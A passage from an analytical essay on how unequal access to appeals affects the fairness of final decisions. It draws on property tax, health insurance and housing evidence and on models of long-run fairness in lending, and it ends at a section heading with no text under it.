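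Assessors replied to 42% of the emails. The reply rate was 45% for white names, 44% for Hispanic names and 37% for Black names, and it was 44% for men and 40% for women. These are differences in help with filing, since nobody in the experiment had appealed yet. An owner who gets no reply may miss the deadline, and appeal records will not show this.

The emails that mentioned evidence were meant to test why assessors treated people differently. An assessor who ignores Black owners because she assumes their complaints are unfounded should answer when they say they have proof, while one who dislikes Black owners should still ignore them. Mentioning evidence didn't narrow the gap between white and Black names, which was 5 points without evidence and 10 points with it. The gap between men and women, which had favoured men, shrank from 7 points to 2. Holz and colleagues take this as suggestive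 evidence of hostility towards Black owners and of mistaken assumptions about women.

I find the difference in replies convincing, but the explanation less so. Mentioning evidence barely changed the overall reply rate, so assessors may not have paid much attention to it. The narrowing for women could also have been due to chance.

### Help that widens the gap

In a field experiment in Dallas County, Nathan and Perez-Truglia found that the effort of filing and a sense of fairness affect whether property owners appeal, while party loyalty matters little. They argue that inexpensive help for disadvantaged owners could reduce economic and racial gaps.

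Help that is open to everyone may widen the gap between groups. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave 645 Dallas households a website with personalised information, instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half of them also got an AI chatbot that could answer questions about their case. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without hiring an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The gain was smaller among less advantaged households, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, the chatbot corrects more mistakes in every group but also widens the gap between their correction rates.

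### When unequal appeals leave the outcome almost unchanged

The clearest contrary evidence also comes from Cook County. The county replaced its valuation method with a machine-learning model, which reached Chicago in 2021. *Fairness Drift* found that appeals did not undo the model's benefits. It also shows who appealed between 2021 and 2024, using records of about 3.7 million annual home assessments and 498,000 appeals.

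The table compares homes of the same type in the same township and year. The third column shows the difference associated with an assessment about 2.7 times as high, for example $540,000 instead of $200,000. The last column compares homes with the same assessed value in neighbourhoods where everyone is Black or Hispanic and neighbourhoods where nobody is.

| | Average | Home assessed 2.7 times higher | All-minority neighbourhood |
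|---|---|---|---|
| Filed an appeal | 13.4% | 6.5 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| Hired an agent, among those who filed | 61.9% | no clear difference | 12.4 points lower |
| Got a lower value, among those who filed | 50.4% | 22.9 points higher | 7.7 points higher |
| Size of the cut, among those who filed | 4.6% | 3.0 points larger | 2.1 points larger |
| Size of the cut, averaged over all homes | 0.93% | 0.86 points larger | no clear difference |

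Owners of expensive homes do better at every stage of a property tax appeal. Assessors tend to value expensive homes at a smaller fraction of their price than cheap homes, so this advantage can't come from having been overassessed more. Many of these owners' wins probably resemble successful appeals by borrowers whom the lender rightly refused.

The pattern by race is different in the Cook County table. People in minority neighbourhoods file less often and have less professional help, but those who file win more often and get larger cuts. Averaged over all homes, the two effects roughly cancel out. Avenancio-León and Howard's earlier study found instead that Black owners did worse at every stage, but it compared Black and white neighbours under the old valuation system, whereas the newer figures compare whole neighbourhoods after the reform.

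*Fairness Drift* suggests that people in minority neighbourhoods may appeal mainly when the error is obvious. If so, their high win rate is a poor guide to how well the system serves them. Suppose 100 owners in each of two neighbourhoods have assessments that are too high. In the first, 60 appeal and 30 win. In the second, only the 20 with the most blatant errors appeal, and 14 win. The second neighbourhood has the higher win rate, 70% against 50%, even though fewer of its mistakes were corrected. The Cook County data are not enough to establish whether this is happening, because they do not show which of the owners who did not appeal had been over-assessed.

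Appeals had almost no effect on the reform's results. Before the reform, a Chicago home worth 2.7 times as much as another had an assessment ratio about 35% lower, so its owner paid tax at a much lower effective rate. The reform cut that difference to about 19%, halving the bias on the study's scale. On that scale, the reform's effect was 0.216 in the values the assessor first mailed out, 0.219 after appeals to the assessor, and 0.216 after further appeals to the county's Board of Review. Appeals also barely changed the pre-reform bias.

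The likely reason is that appeals change too little. They altered the assessed value of about 15% of the homes that sold, and the average cut across all homes sold was 1.2%. The assessor's average error in Chicago was 40% before the reform and 28% after it. Appeals that change so little leave final assessments close to the original ones, even when there are large differences in who appeals.

The result is weaker evidence about a system with more generous appeals. It also concerns the average disparity between cheap and expensive homes, so individual owners who never filed an appeal could still have lost a lot.

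### Health insurance

Patients with American marketplace health insurance rarely appeal when an insurer refuses to pay a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses federal data on plans that people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov. In 2024, insurers refused to pay about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of such claims. Patients appealed about 263,000 of those refusals, roughly three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals.

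So appeals reversed about one refusal in a thousand. Many of the refusals were right, so this figure is not the share of mistakes that were corrected. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were that the care was not medically necessary. A quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, 13% were that the plan did not cover the service, and 36% were "other". The data do not link the reasons to the appeals, so nobody can tell from them how many patients appealed against a mistake.

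A rough bound is still possible. If only a tenth of the refusals were mistakes, and every refusal that an insurer reversed was one of them, appeals would have corrected about 1% of the mistakes. (Clinics also fix some errors by resubmitting the bill, and the figures leave out refusals that end that way.)

When appeals correct so few mistakes, group differences in appealing hardly affect the final error rate. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 20% of valid claims in two groups, and appeals correct 1% of those mistakes in one group and 0.1% in the other. The final error rates are 19.8% and 19.98%, a difference of only 0.18 percentage points, even though the first group gets mistakes corrected ten times as often.

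Insurers often require approval before treatment, called prior authorisation, and more patients might get it if they appealed refusals. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (employercoverage, 2026) summarises a KFF analysis in which Marketplace insurers refused an average of 18% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed an average of 43% of the refusals that patients appealed. The people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show that 43% of all refusals were wrong.

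These figures don't show whether poorer or minority patients appeal less or win less, because insurers report only totals, not who appealed. The nearest evidence is KFF's 2023 survey, in which 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans, 45% among people on Medicaid, the programme for those on low incomes, and 34% among people with Marketplace plans. These differences in awareness may affect who appeals.

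### Land and housing in India and the United States

Appeal records leave out people who gave up before they filed, but interviews can reach some of them. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India, and housing assistance near Boston, along with officials and the charity workers, case managers and lawyers who help applicants. No algorithms made the decisions in either place, and the study is too small to estimate rates, but it shows where in the process people drop out.

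The applicants near Chennai were Irula, an Indigenous community that the Indian state recognises as historically disadvantaged. Officials asked for bribes, forgot applications or claimed never to have received them. Many of the women did not want to face an official alone. Some residents said a village leader had moved them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. Workers from a local charity went to offices with applicants, kept dated copies and asked officials to sign them at each visit.

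The Irula applicants were still willing to challenge decisions, especially as a group. Officials had repeatedly refused one woman a card that entitles widows to benefits, because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. They had also refused others like her. When she and the others protested together and the press took notice, the district's chief official issued the cards at once.

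Near Boston the rules were clearer and applicants had a formal right to appeal, but some did not want to use it. One woman who had immigrated from El Salvador said she did not like "to stir up trouble". When the housing authority refused to give her family priority, she appealed with a case manager's help and won. She never understood the reason for the refusal and said she would not appeal again. Without that help, the authority's records would have shown an undisputed refusal.

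Other applicants near Boston lost their chance without choosing to. They usually had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and some lived in shelters, had moved or could not read English. One staff member waited a few extra days before refusing people in shelters and used Google Translate for those she knew did not speak English. She did this on her own initiative, and it helped only the applicants whose situation she knew.

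Some of the gap near Boston also comes from who wins after contesting a decision. Disability law can require a housing authority to make exceptions, but applicants who qualify often don't know the legal term, and lawyers said officials might not act on the facts without it. One lawyer contrasted a tenant who apologises and promises it won't happen again with a lawyer who explains that the tenant is in treatment and that the doctor will review the medication. The facts may be the same, but the lawyer's version gives the hearing officer a reason to change the decision.

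These interviews can't show how many refusals were mistakes, and some were not. One woman accepted that she had no legal defence when the authority ended her housing voucher, though she still wished someone had stood beside her at the hearing. Karusala and colleagues recruited many of their interviewees through charities and lawyers, so people with nobody to help them are probably missing from the sample.

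The interviews also show that a group's ability to get mistakes corrected depends heavily on who is available to help. Near Chennai, the charity's workers belonged to the community, went door to door and knew which families lacked which documents. A poor group with that kind of support could get more mistakes corrected than a richer group without it, as in the earlier example where a charity handled one group's appeals. Near Boston, case managers and lawyers had trouble finding people in time, and money was short. An official at one housing authority said that most legal organisations there concentrated on keeping people in their homes, and that fewer took on applicants whom the authority had refused.

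## When a difference in corrected errors grows over repeated decisions

People apply for loans, jobs, housing and benefits many times in their lives, so an uncorrected mistake can affect later decisions. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses two people with the same prospects, and only one gets the refusal overturned. They will be in different positions when they next apply, even if the lender's error rates are the same for both their groups. This is an example of feedback, in which decisions change people's circumstances, or the data institutions hold about them, and those changes affect later decisions.

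### When losing makes the next appeal harder

An applicant who is wrongly refused a car loan may have to turn down a better job that would have given her the savings and free time an appeal takes. She would then be less likely to contest the next wrongful refusal.

An invented example shows how this can build up. Groups E and F start with the correction rates they had before, 48% and 10%. Each group has a resource index, one number for the money, time, documents and useful contacts of its average good payer, and its correction rate is always half that index. E's index therefore starts at 0.96 and F's at 0.20. Every round, both groups gain 0.15 from work and other income. The lender wrongly refuses 20% of the good payers in each group, and a refusal that stands costs the person one unit, so each group loses 0.2 × (1 − correction rate). Then

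next index = index + 0.15 − 0.2 × (1 − index / 2) = 1.1 × index − 0.05.

Subtracting F's index from E's cancels the 0.05, which leaves

next gap = 1.1 × gap.

| Round | E's index | F's index | Gap | E's final false negative rate | F's final false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 9.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 9.4% | 18.6% |
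| 3 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 8.9% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 7.6% | 19.8% |

The gap grows by 10% each round, even though the lender's false negative rate is 20% for both groups at every first decision. An auditor who checked only first decisions would find nothing wrong in any round.

Most of this growth would happen even if losing an appeal had no effect on the next one. If the correction rates stayed at 48% and 10%, the gap would widen by 0.076 every round and reach 1.14 after five. The link between resources and appeals adds only another 0.08. It would matter more over a longer period, but the 10% rule stops in the sixth round, when F's index reaches zero.

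The 0.15 that both groups gain has no effect on the gap. If they gained 0.20 instead, both would get richer every round, but F would still fall further behind, with the same gap of 1.22 after five rounds.

### What the growth depends on

Resources also fade. People spend their savings, documents go out of date and a helpful caseworker changes jobs. If a share of each group's index fades every round, then

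growth of the gap = first false negative rate × cost of an uncorrected error × rise in the correction rate per unit of resources − share that fades.

In the example this is 20% × 1 × 0.5, or 10%, minus the share that fades, so the gap grows only if less than 10% fades each round. If exactly 10% fades, both groups lose 0.05 a round and the gap stays at 0.76 until F has nothing left. The length of a round matters a lot, because people may keep most of their savings between monthly benefit decisions but much less between mortgage applications ten years apart.

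If both groups had the same fixed correction rate, they would lose the same amount every round, so the gap would stop growing and stay at 0.76.

The formula also suggests that compounding is negligible unless appeals correct many mistakes and correct them very unequally. In the earlier insurance example, appeals corrected 1% of one group's mistakes and 0.1% of the other's. If the same difference in resources produced those rates, the gap would grow by only about 0.2% a round, and almost any fading would outweigh that growth.

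### Errors that enter the records

A refusal that is not overturned also affects later data. Suppose the lender builds its next system from the earlier auditor's file, which counts only people who got a loan and repaid it as good payers, giving 448 in E and 410 in F. The new system would rate F as the riskier group.

If the new system reproduced the file perfectly, it would refuse 10.4% of E's good payers and 18% of F's at the first decision. But it would make no errors in either group when measured against the file, so it would satisfy equalized odds. The difference that began with appeals would now appear in first decisions, and an auditor using the same file could not detect it.

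A lender that learns only from people who got loans would avoid this, because it would see about 88% of them repay in both groups and have no reason to mark F down. The risk is greatest when an institution treats its own decision as the truth, as when an agency records a fraud finding as fraud because nobody challenged it.

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop more generally. A court system that is biased against a group gives its members longer sentences, which may make it harder for them to reintegrate after release. More of them may then reoffend, and the next system learns from those reoffences. The paper models the bias as growing like compound interest, at a rate set by how much each new system amplifies the bias in its data. It cites evidence that AI models amplify such bias, but its own model is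 a toy one, and it has no field data on successive systems.

A common way to fill in the missing outcomes is to use another model's predictions of who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to narrow the measured gap between groups may do so by exploiting errors in those predictions, leaving the true gap unchanged. It gives sufficient conditions for keeping the true gap under a chosen limit, one of which is that the measured gap stays under half that limit. To meet them, a lender that wanted a true gap of at most 10 points would have to keep the measured gap under 5, and would also have to control how many people it refuses and how wrong the predictions are.

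### One round of lending

Researchers have worked out the effects of fairness rules over time in some detail, but none of the models discussed here includes a way for applicants to contest a refusal.

Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a single round of lending. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score, defaulting takes away 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It refuses people whose chance is between two thirds and 80%, although loans would raise their scores on average.

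Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. In the earlier lending example, lending only to group B's 90% band, a tenth of the group, raises B's average score by 5.3 points. Adding the 70% band raises the gain to its peak of 6.0. A loan to someone in the 30% band lowers that person's expected score by 82.5 points, so the gain falls to zero once about 27% of the group has loans. Lending beyond that point leaves the group worse off than no lending at all, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

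The lender's position on this curve under a fairness rule depends on how much bad loans cost it. The table applies their score changes to groups A and B. Each cell gives the change in group A's average score, then group B's.

| A bad loan loses | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times what a good one earns | +13.1 / +5.3 | +13.1 / +5.8 | +13.1 / +5.7 |
| as much as a good one earns | +15.0 / +6.0 | +13.4 / +6.0 | +13.5 / +4.3 |
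| half as much | +15.0 / +6.0 | +15.0 / −20.4 | −2.5 / −27.0 |

Equal opportunity helps group B slightly in the top row, where the lender had been refusing people who would have gained from a loan. In the middle row it doesn't help B, and A loses some good loans. In the bottom row it leads the lender to approve many applicants in the 30% band, and B's average score falls sharply. Equalized odds looked best in that case when we counted only good payers with loans, but it is the worst option for both groups when we also count the damage that default does to borrowers.

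Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results for equal opportunity and demographic parity. They show that a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm if it is stricter than borrowers' interests require. Equal opportunity can produce better or worse outcomes than that lender's policy. It can lead to too much lending when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, because the lender loses little by overlending to that group to keep its profitable business with the larger one. It can also lead to too little lending when the disadvantaged group has fewer loans overall but a higher true positive rate, so that equalising the rates cuts its loans.

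They then simulated the rules on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, but only for Black and white borrowers. When a bad loan cost the bank four times what a good one earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on it as maximising profit. When a bad loan cost ten times as much, none of the rules caused active harm. They also found that a fairness rule is more likely to help a group if the bank underestimates the group's scores and so lends it too little.

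Their most relevant remark for appeals is that a higher false negative rate in one group should, under natural assumptions, widen the gap between groups. After appeals, F has the higher false negative rate. With their score changes, the first decisions raise the average score by 22.5 points in both E and F. Successful appeals then add 1.6 points in E and 0.1 in F. The gap therefore widens by 1.5 points a round, which is small compared with the 22.5-point gain from the first decisions.

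### Where the groups end up

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, model the process over many rounds. Each person either qualifies or doesn't, and their chance of qualifying in the next round depends on their group, whether they qualify now and whether the institution accepted them. The institution sees only an imperfect signal, such as a score, and each round it chooses the most profitable thresholds that the fairness rule allows. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium always exists, meaning a share of qualified people in each group that would stay the same from then on. Most of their results concern cases with only one equilibrium.

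Whether a fairness rule helps depends on how people react to acceptance. Being accepted may help them qualify in future, as when a loan pays for training, or it may reduce their motivation to stay qualified. When two groups' scores are distributed alike but the groups react differently to decisions, equal opportunity narrows the long-run gap between them if the first effect is stronger. If the loss of motivation is stronger, it widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

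If the groups react in the same way but scores underrate one group, equal opportunity narrows the gap, provided that acceptance helps the people accepted and good loans earn enough relative to what bad ones lose. But if the groups would have become equal without any rule, and their scores are distributed differently, equal opportunity makes them unequal.

Appeals can be added to this framework as a difference in what refusal does to people. Suppose that 90% of qualified people stay qualified if they have a loan and 50% if they don't, and that 40% of unqualified people become qualified with a loan and 20% without. A wrongly refused person who wins an appeal has the same prospects as someone the lender accepted at once. The first decision accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of the others in both groups, as before, and the correction rates stay at 48% in E and 10% in F. (To keep it simple,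 unqualified people don't appeal.)

If half of each group qualifies at the start, the qualified shares differ by 1.5 points after one round and eventually settle at 61% in E and 56% in F. Unequal appeals have created a lasting difference in base rates between groups that began the same. By McNamara's relation, F's loan rate would then be about 3.3 points lower than E's even at the first decision, with error rates still equal. The gap stops growing because the correction rates are fixed, whereas in the resource example they change with the gap.

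Zhang and colleagues simulated the process on the same credit data. Among other things, they varied the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a refusal, which measures how much damage a wrongful refusal does. Equal opportunity could lead to equality when the damage was small, but when it was large, equal opportunity widened the gap as loans became more helpful to people who did not yet qualify. Demographic parity generally left the groups closer together. In simulations using COMPAS data, the rates did not always settle, and they oscillated in 29% of the settings where loss of motivation dominated.

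Chance can also separate groups that start out equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models generations competing for a limited resource such as college places, and finds that groups can drift apart again after reaching parity. If members of the advantaged group also help each other, the gap quickly becomes persistent, and in the worst case one group loses access to the resource altogether. More college places may reduce the effect.

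### When people respond to the error rates

The results so far cover how people react to decisions they have received. People may also decide in advance whether qualifying is worth the effort, and this gives one of the better arguments for equal error rates.

In Penn and Patty (2026), *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, each person chooses whether to meet a requirement, such as paying taxes or keeping up with regulations. A person does so if

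cost of qualifying ≤ value of the favourable decision × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

A system that is as likely to accept people who don't qualify as people who do gives nobody a reason to qualify. If two groups have the same error rates and the same amount at stake, their members have the same incentive to qualify. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) argue that if people's preferences don't depend on their group, error rates must be equal for nobody to envy the other group before the decision. They also describe earlier work by Jung and colleagues, in which the rule that best discourages crime typically has equal error rates.

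Appeals weaken this argument, because people who look ahead care about the final decision. After the appeals described earlier, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 76.9 points in E and 71.1 in F. Suppose a loan is worth one unit, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between zero and one unit in both groups. Then about 77% of E's members would make the effort to qualify, but only 71% of F's. The lender would see different base rates and might take them for a difference in character, when the only difference is in who wins appeals. (The effort of appealing would change both figures.)

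Equal incentives also don't guarantee equal behaviour. In Penn and Patty's example, the average cost of qualifying differs by one unit between two groups. With equal error rates and equal stakes, fewer members of the group with higher costs qualify, and Chouldechova's equation then implies that predictive parity fails. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity by changing the stakes to equalise the base rates. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the group with higher costs would need a reward 1.43 units larger for the same decision.

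Penn and Patty do not recommend this, and point out that it replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another. An institution can sometimes satisfy both criteria with equal stakes, but in some of these cases it can do so only by discouraging people from qualifying. They also limit the argument to behaviour people can still choose, so it doesn't apply to a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

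### Simulations in which fairness adjustments did little

In *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts* (2022), Jorgensen, Black and colleagues tested whether the problems Liu and colleagues described also occur with ordinary machine learning models and fairness software. They used the 2003 credit data with the same 75-point gains and 150-point losses. Most of the fairness adjustments did not improve the disadvantaged group's average score, and the rest improved it only slightly.

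Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) then ran a larger experiment in *Not So Fair*. They generated 100,000 applicants from the credit data, 12% of them Black, and trained four types of model with and without each of five fairness rules. About 34% of the Black applicants would repay, close to group B's 32%. The adjustments worked as intended, and for one type of model the gap in equalized odds fell from 24 points to 4. Accuracy fell by one to four points in the models that started at 88%.

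Black applicants' average scores were lower under most of the rules, including equalized odds and equal opportunity, than with no adjustment. Only a rule that equalises the overall error rate did about as well as no adjustment. White applicants gained under every rule. When Jorgensen and colleagues set the loss from a default equal to the gain from a repayment, at 100 points, only demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score, but equalized odds and equal opportunity still left it lower than no adjustment did. The rules did less harm when Black applicants were a larger share of the data, and the differences almost vanished when they were the majority. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that overlending is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small.

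These results give strong reason for caution about lending to people who are likely to default. They are less informative about wrongful refusals, because refused applicants keep the same score, so a good payer who is refused loses only the chance to gain 75 points. In the bottom row of the table for groups A and B, equal opportunity gives loans to 96 more of B's good payers than a single threshold does. A wrongful refusal would have to harm each of them by a further 275 points, almost twice the loss from a default, for equal opportunity to leave B better off. That is implausible for a car loan, but it might be true for decisions on housing or medical care.

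### What stops or reverses the growth

Institutions can close the gap by accepting people who would benefit from the decision, even at a small loss to the institution. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call these applicants investment candidates. If scores change as Liu and colleagues assumed, a bank that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment would find them among applicants with a 67% to 80% chance. Jabbari and Wang define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions, not as equal error rates. Achieving this in a single round can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups are nearly identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores can eliminate the gap at low cost.

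A fairer policy can also reduce the lender's losses, if fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies that give different weights to the lender's losses and to fairness, and evaluates each on the population it produces. A fairer policy can do better than a less fair one on both measures when accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused them. On credit score data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse on both measures than a policy that gave it more.

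Valdrighi and colleagues caution that a lender measuring its losses by the accuracy of its predictions can appear to gain because its applicants have become less qualified, and so easier to refuse correctly. An improvement in the lender's figures is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

Changing what happens after a decision can reduce inequality more than changing the decision itself. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model mortgage lending with one threshold for everyone, because American law forbids lenders from setting different thresholds by race. In their model, borrowers who pay on time become more likely to repay in future, and those who pay late become less likely to. Under some conditions, every threshold either preserves the inequality or hurts the better-off group without helping the worse-off group. Zhang and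 Hosoi therefore look at softer penalties for late payment, either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group.

The effect can be large. If a default lowered a group B borrower's score by 30 points instead of 150, equal opportunity in the bottom row of the table would raise the group's average score by 11.3 points instead of lowering it by 20.4. A single threshold would raise the average slightly less, by 10.8 points.

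Zhang, Tu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, anything that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified raises the long-run share who qualify, whether the institution accepted or refused them. If the groups react very differently to decisions, only this kind of support can equalise that share across the groups, whatever thresholds the institution chooses.

Measuring fairness over the whole period would at least reveal the problem. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example with two rounds of loan applications. In the first round, a bank refuses all its applicants, one blue and 100 red. In the second, it accepts all its applicants, 100 blue and one red. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each round, but overall the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and one of 101 red ones.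 Xu and colleagues calculate each group's rate from its total decisions across rounds, and they train systems to keep these rates close. The same method could count the loans that stand after appeals.

When the difference grows, a group with many uncorrected refusals may also attract the attention of a charity, a lawyer or a newspaper, as the women near Chennai did when they protested together over their benefit cards. This attention raises the group's correction rate at the point where the resource example predicts a fall.

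### The missing field data

Every long-run result described here is a proof or a simulation. Several of the simulations use the same credit data from 2003, which record each person's score once and whether they defaulted over the following two years. Researchers have to assume what happens afterwards, including the 75 points gained for repaying and the 150 lost for defaulting, and the conclusions can change with those assumptions.

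A direct test would have to follow the same people through several decisions and identify which decisions were mistakes, who contested them and what happened to those who didn't. Property tax records come closest to allowing this, since assessors value the same homes repeatedly. But the Cook County studies compared owners with each other within the same year, so they can't show whether an owner who overpays one year is less likely to appeal the next.

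Property tax may also be the wrong place to look for compounding, because an extra $300 to $390 a year probably does little to change whether a homeowner can appeal. A wrongful refusal of housing, a job or disability benefits could affect a person's ability to appeal much more, but records in those areas seldom show which refusals were mistakes.

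## Ways to make final decisions more equal, and what the law requires

An institution can try to narrow the gap before it has that evidence. The table shows how several remedies would affect groups E and F. The lender at first refuses 20% of good payers in each group, and appeals correct 48% of those mistakes in E and 10% in F. The last column counts people out of 1,000 good payers, 500 in each group.

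| Remedy | Final false negative rate, E | Final false negative rate, F | Gap | Good payers still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 18% | 7.6 points | 142 |
| Halve first errors in both groups | 5.2% | 9% | 3.8 points | 71 |
| Cut F's first error rate to 11.6% | 10.4% | 10.4% | none | 104 |
| Review every refusal | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 70 |
| Help F file as often as E | 10.4% | 14% | 3.6 points | 122 |
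| Help F file and win as often as E | 10.4% | 10.4% | none | 104 |
| Back payment to people who win | 10.4% | 18% | 7.6 points | 142 |

### Fewer mistakes at the first decision

Halving the error rate of the first decision halves the gap between the groups' final error rates, and people benefit without having to file anything. Both final rates fall by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

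Better prediction doesn't always reduce bias. Cook County's new valuation model halved the bias against cheap homes in Chicago, but *Fairness Drift* found that it made no measurable difference to that bias in the suburbs. In the northern suburbs, the old values were already fairly accurate, with an average error of 17.1%, and the new model only lowered the error to 15.9%.

In the southern suburbs, rising house prices had already made assessments somewhat more equal before the new model was introduced. Assessments stay fixed between updates. From 2017 to 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth, so owners of cheap homes became less over-assessed. The boom stalled in 2023, the year the new model was introduced, and the model's values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

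### A lower bar for one group

The lender could instead set unequal false negative rates in its first decisions so that the rates are equal after appeals. If E's first false negative rate stays at 20%, F's must fall to about 11.6%, which means lending to 42 more good payers in F. If the next applicants in line have a 30% chance of repaying, like the third score band in groups A and B, the lender must accept 140 more applicants to reach those 42. F's false positive rate then rises from 10% to about 30%.

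The extra loans go to F as a group, but individuals in either group can have trouble appealing. A good payer in E who has nobody to help her and never appeals has a 20% chance of ending up without a loan. A similar payer in F has an 11.6% chance. By Long's test, the payer in E has a reason to prefer being in F, and so perhaps a complaint.

The adjustment also goes out of date. If a charity started handling F's appeals and raised its correction rate to 48%, F's final rate would drop to 6% while E's stayed at 10.4%. A lender that compensates for a bad appeals process also has less reason to fix it. The main advantage of a lower bar is speed, since a lender can change a threshold in a day but may need years to make its appeals work for everyone.

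If E and F differ by race or sex, American law rules this out in most settings. Lenders may not set thresholds that way, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven broke the law when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done much better on it. The city feared a discrimination suit, but the Court required strong evidence that it would have lost. A lender has more freedom if E and F are income groups.

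### Reviewing every refusal

Automatic review removes the need to appeal, so it would close the gap in filing but not the gap in winning. If reviewers looked at every refusal and reversed the wrongful ones as often as they now do on appeal (80% in E, 50% in F), the final wrongful refusal rates would be 4% in E and 10% in F. The difference would shrink from 7.6 to 6 percentage points, but a good payer in F would be 2.5 times as likely as one in E to end up without a loan, up from 1.7 times.

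Those success rates are probably too high. People who don't appeal may have weaker evidence, and a reviewer who hears nothing from the applicant has only the information the system used. Such a review can catch a clerical error, such as a court judgment in the wrong person's file, but it is unlikely to help someone whose case depends on facts the lender never collected.

The reviewers would also have to examine 1,100 refusals instead of 260 appeals. If they mistakenly reversed 10% of the justified refusals, as in the earlier example, the lender would gain 130 good loans and 90 bad ones. The net gain would be worth 40 good loans, the same as with voluntary appeals, but the lender would profit only if each review cost less than 3.6% of what a good loan earns, compared with about 15% before. Few lenders would do this voluntarily, but a regulator might still require it because 72 more good payers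 would get loans.

Opponents of broad review rights worry about the workload. In *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), about a state law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the technology trade association CCIA argued that a right to human review of every routine decision would spread staff too thin to help the people with the most at stake.

A version that needs fewer reviews would send reviewers only the refusals most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that scores each applicant twice, the second time with characteristics such as race, sex and age set to those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, the tool flags it. In tests on public data, reviewing 5% of decisions chosen this way found 55% of the people who had lost a favourable decision because of those characteristics, compared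 with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

The tool can only detect the influence of characteristics it is set up to check. If a good payer in F was scored too low for some other reason, the tool would not flag her refusal, so this kind of targeting is better at finding discrimination than ordinary mistakes.

### Help with filing and evidence

Help can in principle close the whole gap, but the result depends on who uses it. Suppose a general campaign raises filing by 20 points in both groups, to 80% in E and 40% in F. The final error rates fall to 7.2% in E and 16% in F, and the gap grows from 7.6 points to 8.8. If the campaign instead persuades half of the people in each group who would not have filed, filing still rises to 80% in E but reaches 60% in F, and the gap shrinks to 6.8 points.

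Help with evidence has more effect when more people file. Raising F's success rate to E's level lowers F's final rate by 1.2 points at its present filing rate, but by 3.6 points if F files as often as E.

*Contestability on the Margins*, from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, summarises the interviews with housing applicants near Chennai and Boston. Explaining a refusal was necessary but rarely enough, so the summary recommends paying for outreach by the charities and lawyers who help applicants. It also suggests that agencies ask applicants whether they would like someone to contact them, instead of printing a phone number and leaving them to call.

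Some applicants can be helped before they are refused. Near Boston, applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before a housing authority turned them down over a criminal record. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that software could ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold. In the example, this would lower the initial error rate, so people in F would benefit without winning an appeal.

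### Payment for the time a mistake lasted

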